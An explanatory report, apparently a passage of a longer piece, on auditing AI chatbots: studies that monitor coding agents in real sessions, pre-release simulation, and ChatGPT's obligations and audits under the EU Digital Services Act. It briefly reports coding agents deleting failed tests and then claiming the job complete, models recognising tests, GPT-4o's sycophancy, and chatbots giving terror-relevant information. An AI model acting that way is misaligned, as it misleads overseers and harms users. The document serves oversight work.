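Auditors can study real conversations to avoid the problem of models recognising tests. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) used a language model to judge about 8,600 real sessions in which AI agents wrote software. The judge looked for overselling, such as an agent deleting a test it had failed to convert and then reporting the job complete. It found severe cases in 1.8% of 4,788 sessions from a public collection, with a margin of error of about 0.4 percentage points.

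The rate was only 0.1% in sessions from Transluce, the research organisation that ran the study. The two groups may have used different models for different work, so neither rate necessarily applies to another company. Zhang also warns against using the data to rank models, because each model handled a different, non-random set of sessions. A controlled test is much better for comparing models because every model gets the same tasks.

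Monitoring also begins only after people start using the product. OpenAI watched its early data for two days in April 2025 before it acted, and by then every ChatGPT user had the update. Outsiders can seldom monitor even then, because they can't see users' conversations. Monitors that read an agent's reasoning are also becoming less dependable, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute.

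OpenAI has tried to get some of the benefits of real traffic before release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes a method that simulates a new model's ordinary use to estimate how often it will misbehave. Models suspected a test about as rarely in these simulations as in real use. The simulation's estimates were closer to the actual rates than the previous model's rates were for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency had changed a lot. A method no better than using the previous model's rates would do at least this well about 11% of the time, so the result is encouraging but not strong evidence.

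Auditors still have to decide what to look for in simulated and real conversations. A simulation run on GPT-4o in April 2025 would have produced plenty of flattery, but the results would not have shown a problem unless someone had told the judge to count flattery. Developers can fill such gaps in the next round of tests by adding failures seen in use. After pausing internal use of a model built for long tasks, OpenAI turned the failures it had observed into new tests and found that improving the model's results on them also made it safer in production.

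## ChatGPT under the EU Digital Services Act: audits required by law

OpenAI itself chose which tests GPT-4o had to pass in April 2025. From around the start of 2027, EU law will require the company to assess ChatGPT's risks every year, reduce them, and pay an independent auditor to check that it has done so.

The European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under the DSA on 31 August 2026. The threshold is 45 million average monthly users in the EU, and ChatGPT's search function had 159.1 million. *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (Rijo, 2026) places it between Microsoft's Bing (119 million) and Google Search (364 million), previously the only two search engines in the category. The companies supply these figures, and the Commission doesn't vouch for their methods, but OpenAI would have to have overcounted by a factor of about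 3.5 for ChatGPT to fall below the threshold. The number has since grown to 185.6 million for the six months to 30 September 2026, according to OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*.

### How much of ChatGPT the duties cover

EU lawmakers finished the DSA shortly before ChatGPT launched. They defined a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites, so it was unclear whether a chatbot that writes a single answer qualifies. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued that it does, because the definition should depend on what a service is for. The Commission took the same view and called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that responds to prompts partly by searching the web.

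It is still unclear which parts of ChatGPT the duties cover. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that the figure of 159.1 million users covers only search, and that ChatGPT can answer without searching. The designation doesn't seem to separate the two functions. One precedent favours a narrow reading, since the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its private messages. But the DSA requires companies to assess risks from a service's "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function could be one.

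An auditor who examined only ChatGPT's search feature could miss faults like the sycophancy of April 2025, because people who ask a chatbot for personal advice often need no web search. The wider reading of the Act, which covers more than search, seems stronger to the extent that the same model writes the answer with or without a search, because its faults can then appear either way.

According to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a Very Large Online Platform*, the Commission indicated in October 2025 that the DSA could also cover large AI models built into a service it had already designated. By that reasoning, X's existing duties under the DSA would extend to its use of Grok in its feed.

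### When the duties begin

Press reports give different dates for the deadline. Rijo gives the end of December 2026. The summary of *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the end of November, although the article itself gives four months. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* gives the services four months from notification, "i.e. by January 2027". The DSA also sets four months from notification (Council of the EU, 2022). If OpenAI received the decision on the day of the announcement, the four months end on 31 December, so the December and January dates refer to the same deadline and the November date is a month too early.

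The other deadlines follow from that date.

| Approximate date | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | OpenAI must have finished its first risk assessment, and the first audited period begins |
| End of December 2027 | The auditor must have finished the first report, and the second risk assessment is due |
| One month after OpenAI receives any recommendations | OpenAI must adopt a report on how it will carry them out, or justify not doing so |
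| End of March 2028 | Last date for publishing the first audit report, if OpenAI receives it at the end of December |

The last deadline also applies to the risk assessment, so the public may have to wait 15 months to read it. The Commission and Ireland's media regulator, which supervise ChatGPT together, should get the assessment soon after OpenAI completes it. GPT-6.2 Astra came out less than three months after GPT-6 Astra. At that pace, the first public audit will mostly describe models that OpenAI has already replaced.

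### Assessing and reducing risks

OpenAI must look for four groups of "systemic" risks, meaning risks to society as well as to individual users:

- the spread of illegal content;
- harm to fundamental rights, including free expression, privacy and media pluralism;
- harm to public debate, elections and public security;
- harm to public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being, and gender-based violence.

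For each risk, the company must consider how severe and how likely the risk is, and how much its algorithm design, moderation, terms, advertising and use of data contribute. It must also consider deliberate misuse and differences between regions and languages. Stanusch and colleagues found that chatbots' refusals of election questions varied a great deal between languages. Advertising is relevant because OpenAI announced advertisements in ChatGPT across Europe weeks before the designation.

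OpenAI must repeat the assessment every year, and before it adds any function "likely to have a critical impact" on the risks. There is no settled threshold for a critical impact. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reviews the first 19 audit reports. Auditors told AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search to write clearer policies on when to do an extra assessment, but avoided saying whether any particular feature should have had one. For ChatGPT, the difficult case is a new model. The April 2025 update added no obvious feature but changed how the chatbot treated people in distress. If such updates count, OpenAI may need several extra assessments a year.

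The company then has to take measures that are "reasonable, proportionate and effective". If it found that ChatGPT gave skewed voting advice, as the Dutch authority did, it could retrain the model, direct voters to an established guide or block such requests. The auditor has to compare how the company dealt with the risk before and after the measure, so a written promise to fix the problem shouldn't be enough.

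### Who chooses and pays the auditor

OpenAI will choose the auditor and pay for the audit. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), which contains the detailed audit rules, requires a company to check beforehand that the firm meets the DSA's conditions:

- It has sold the company no other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, and promises to sell none for 12 months afterwards.
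- It has not done the company's DSA audits for more than ten years in a row.
- Its fee does not depend on the result.
- It has expertise in risk management, technical competence and a record of objectivity.

A firm that helped build the company's compliance procedures, or tested its moderation for internal purposes, cannot carry out the DSA audit for a time. A firm that audits the company's accounts can, although it may have a much larger contract to lose if it displeases the company.

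OpenAI can't choose the auditor's methods or samples. It has to provide all the data the audit needs, including personal data, and access to its computer systems, test environments, staff and premises. This includes the access to internal documents and code described at the start, and could include a model's weights if the auditor needs them. The rules also allow for the possibility that a company's test environment may be wrong or misleading, which is sensible given how much chatbots' behaviour differed between the API and the web page in the tests by Wang and colleagues.

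### What "reasonable assurance" means

An auditor must reach each conclusion with "reasonable assurance", which the rules define as "a high but not absolute level of assurance" based on sufficient and appropriate evidence. Reasonable assurance is a professional judgement with no fixed percentage, unlike a 95% confidence interval.

To decide how much work to do, the auditor considers three risks: that the company breaks a duty, that the company's own controls fail to catch the breach, and that the auditor misses it too. If these risks were, for example, 40%, 50% and 20%, the chance of an undetected breach would be 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 4%. To bring it down to 1%, the auditor would have to cut its own chance of missing the breach from 20% to 5%, for instance by running more tests. Better company controls would let the auditor do less, so an auditor who overrates those controls may do too little.

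For each duty, the auditor can reach one of three conclusions:

- **positive**: the company complied;
- **positive with comments**: it complied, but the auditor recommends improvements or has remarks on the company's benchmarks;
- **negative**: it did not comply.

An auditor who can't reach a conclusion has to explain why, in what auditors call a disclaimer. The report also gives an overall opinion, which is negative if any single conclusion is negative.

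This last rule explains why two sets of figures seem to conflict. In the second round of audits, published in late 2025, 19 of 21 services received a negative overall opinion, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* (2026). KPMG's *2024 DSA Audit Reports Benchmark* (2026) puts negative opinions at only 6%, down from 11% a year earlier, but that figure must refer to conclusions on individual duties. If a report covered 50 duties and each had an independent 6% chance of a negative conclusion, about 95% of reports would contain at least one negative conclusion.

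KPMG, which itself audits platforms, calls the change a steady improvement. Companies may have complied better, but the second round also included new services, and some negative conclusions disappeared because an auditor withheld judgement.

### Documents and tests in earlier audits

The audit rules require auditors to analyse evidence about every duty and to test the company's internal controls. They require tests of the algorithms only where the auditor has reasonable doubts or considers tests necessary. The rules' introduction, which mentions chat functions built on language models, advises auditors to assess the company's controls first and choose tests based on how strong those controls are. An auditor who trusts OpenAI's controls might therefore test ChatGPT with few or no prompts.

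*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compares how the first audits of four platforms handled the same three duties. Ernst & Young (EY) audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG audited TikTok.

| Duty | YouTube | Facebook and Instagram | TikTok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let users change how the feed recommends content | Compared recommendations before and after a change of settings | Checked that the option existed and was easy to find | Could not tell whether the options worked throughout the period |
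| Show minors no advertisements based on profiling | Said it had validated how YouTube sorts minors from adults, without giving a method or accuracy | Accepted the age that users state | Disclaimed the broader duty to protect minors and did not examine how TikTok determines age |
| Target no advertisements using sensitive data | Found that advertisers can't select such data | Noted that contracts make the party controlling the data responsible for it | Tested whether the system blocks advertisements containing forbidden keywords |

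Only two of the twelve cases (four platforms, three duties each) clearly involved a test of what an algorithm did: the comparison of YouTube's recommendations and the test of TikTok's keyword filter. The keyword test is quite limited, because an advertiser could reach people with diabetes by targeting those who watch videos about insulin. Solarova and colleagues read only the public versions of the reports, so confidential annexes may describe other tests.

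Albert found that auditors in the first 19 reports similarly relied on paperwork to assess systemic risks. They mostly checked whether a company had documented a risk process, linked each risk to a remedy and written policies that matched the DSA. Zornetta (2026) also studied 19 services' reports in *Beyond Self-Reporting* and found significant problems in how auditors verified the companies' transparency practices.

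Solarova and colleagues trace the weakness to methods designed for financial accounts and office computer systems, where a control that works today will probably work tomorrow. A feed or chatbot can change within days, so they propose that auditors simulate users and measure how the system responds.

An auditor could use the ordinary product to ask ChatGPT 300 varied questions about voting in each of the EU's 24 official languages. If the questions were independent and typical, and ChatGPT had no failures in a language, the rule of three would put the upper limit on its failure rate in that language at about 1%. Collecting answers to all 7,200 questions would take six days, even at Wang and colleagues' cautious pace.

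### A negative finding about X and a disclaimer for TikTok

X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, was the only auditor to reach negative conclusions on systemic risk. According to Albert, FTI found that X had not properly assessed how its recommendations, moderation, advertising and use of data affected the risks. X said it had a separate assessment of data-related risks but failed to produce it. X's "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy leaves more borderline posts up but limits their spread. FTI also criticised X for counting this policy only as a remedy, since leaving such posts up can also create risk.

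X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations, arguing that the Commission was still investigating the same duties and might disagree with FTI. X hired another firm, BDO, for the second round. BDO's *2025 X DSA Audit Report* (2025) has 86 pages, with appendices on test procedures, sampling, audit risks and the firm's own qualifications. But BDO gave no conclusion on the duties for which the Commission was investigating X.

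KPMG had done the same for TikTok in the first round, disclaiming any conclusion on the duty to protect minors because the Commission had open proceedings on it. An industry group that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO recommends disclaimers in many such cases because the Commission may have important evidence the auditor hasn't seen. Albert suspects that auditors also fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them.

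The stated reason is weak because auditors always work with incomplete evidence, and "reasonable assurance" allows for that. If the Commission began investigating ChatGPT's effects on minors, an auditor following this practice might stop giving conclusions on that subject.

### Whether audits paid for by the company are worth having

Critics object that a company can replace an auditor it dislikes, as X did. The DSA allows companies to change auditors, and some other EU laws require them to do so periodically to protect independence. But X's previous auditor had criticised it on duties under investigation, while the new one could be expected to say nothing about them. The audit market is also concentrated. EY, Deloitte and KPMG did 17 of the first 19 audits, and EY audited five of the eight social media platforms, according to DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025).

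The standards are also vague, and auditors base their criteria on benchmarks that the company supplies. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared how eight platforms' auditors checked one duty, the labelling of influencers' advertising. The auditors interpreted the duty differently and varied in rigour, but all eight platforms passed. Solarova and colleagues worry that a platform can fare worse when its auditor is frank. TikTok received worse conclusions where KPMG admitted the limits of its evidence, while YouTube passed on claims that EY did not support with figures. A company may therefore receive a "positive" conclusion for something its auditor never scrutinised.

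According to Compact, every first-round audit report except Wikipedia's contained a negative conclusion, which suggests that auditors are not simply selling approval. The bigger problem is that they seem more willing to fail a client on narrow duties than on broad ones, since only X received a negative conclusion on systemic risk.

The best reply to the critics is that the law gives auditors access that outsiders don't have. Bekavac and Mayer had to stop wherever X's published code relied on a missing setting or an unreleased model, but a DSA auditor can demand both. X also had a duty to hand over its risk assessment, so FTI could discover that X had failed to produce one, which a researcher testing only the feed could not have done.

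That is a good reason to keep the audits, but access only helps if auditors use it. The Commission could address much of the criticism by requiring behavioural tests of every designated chatbot and stating whether an open investigation excuses an auditor from reaching a conclusion.

### Access for researchers

The DSA also gives researchers access to data about ChatGPT, and OpenAI neither chooses nor pays these researchers. To get internal data, they apply to the national regulator, which for OpenAI is Ireland's. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show that they can protect the data and commit to publishing their results free of charge. Their research must concern systemic risks in the EU or the measures against them.

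If the regulator approves, it sends OpenAI a request with a deadline. OpenAI has 15 days to ask for changes, and can do so only if it doesn't have the data or if access would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must then suggest another way to provide suitable data, and the regulator decides within another 15 days.

Researchers at non-profit groups can also use a service's publicly accessible data, even if they don't belong to a research organisation. This will probably help less with ChatGPT than with X, because most conversations are private. Access to internal data could be much more valuable, since researchers could ask for statistics such as how often ChatGPT cites particular news sites. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, is already using this right to study whether Google's AI summaries take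 readers away from news sites.

### Audits under other laws

An Illinois law will require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, from 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first US state law to require such audits. The law applies to developers, whereas the DSA applies to services with many users. The developer of a powerful model with few European users could therefore need an audit in Illinois but not in the EU. OpenAI may face both audits at about the same time, since its first DSA audit report could appear as late as spring 2028.

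Public audit offices can also test chatbots directly. The US Government Accountability Office tested four, and all of them provided information that could help someone carry out a terrorist attack, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026).
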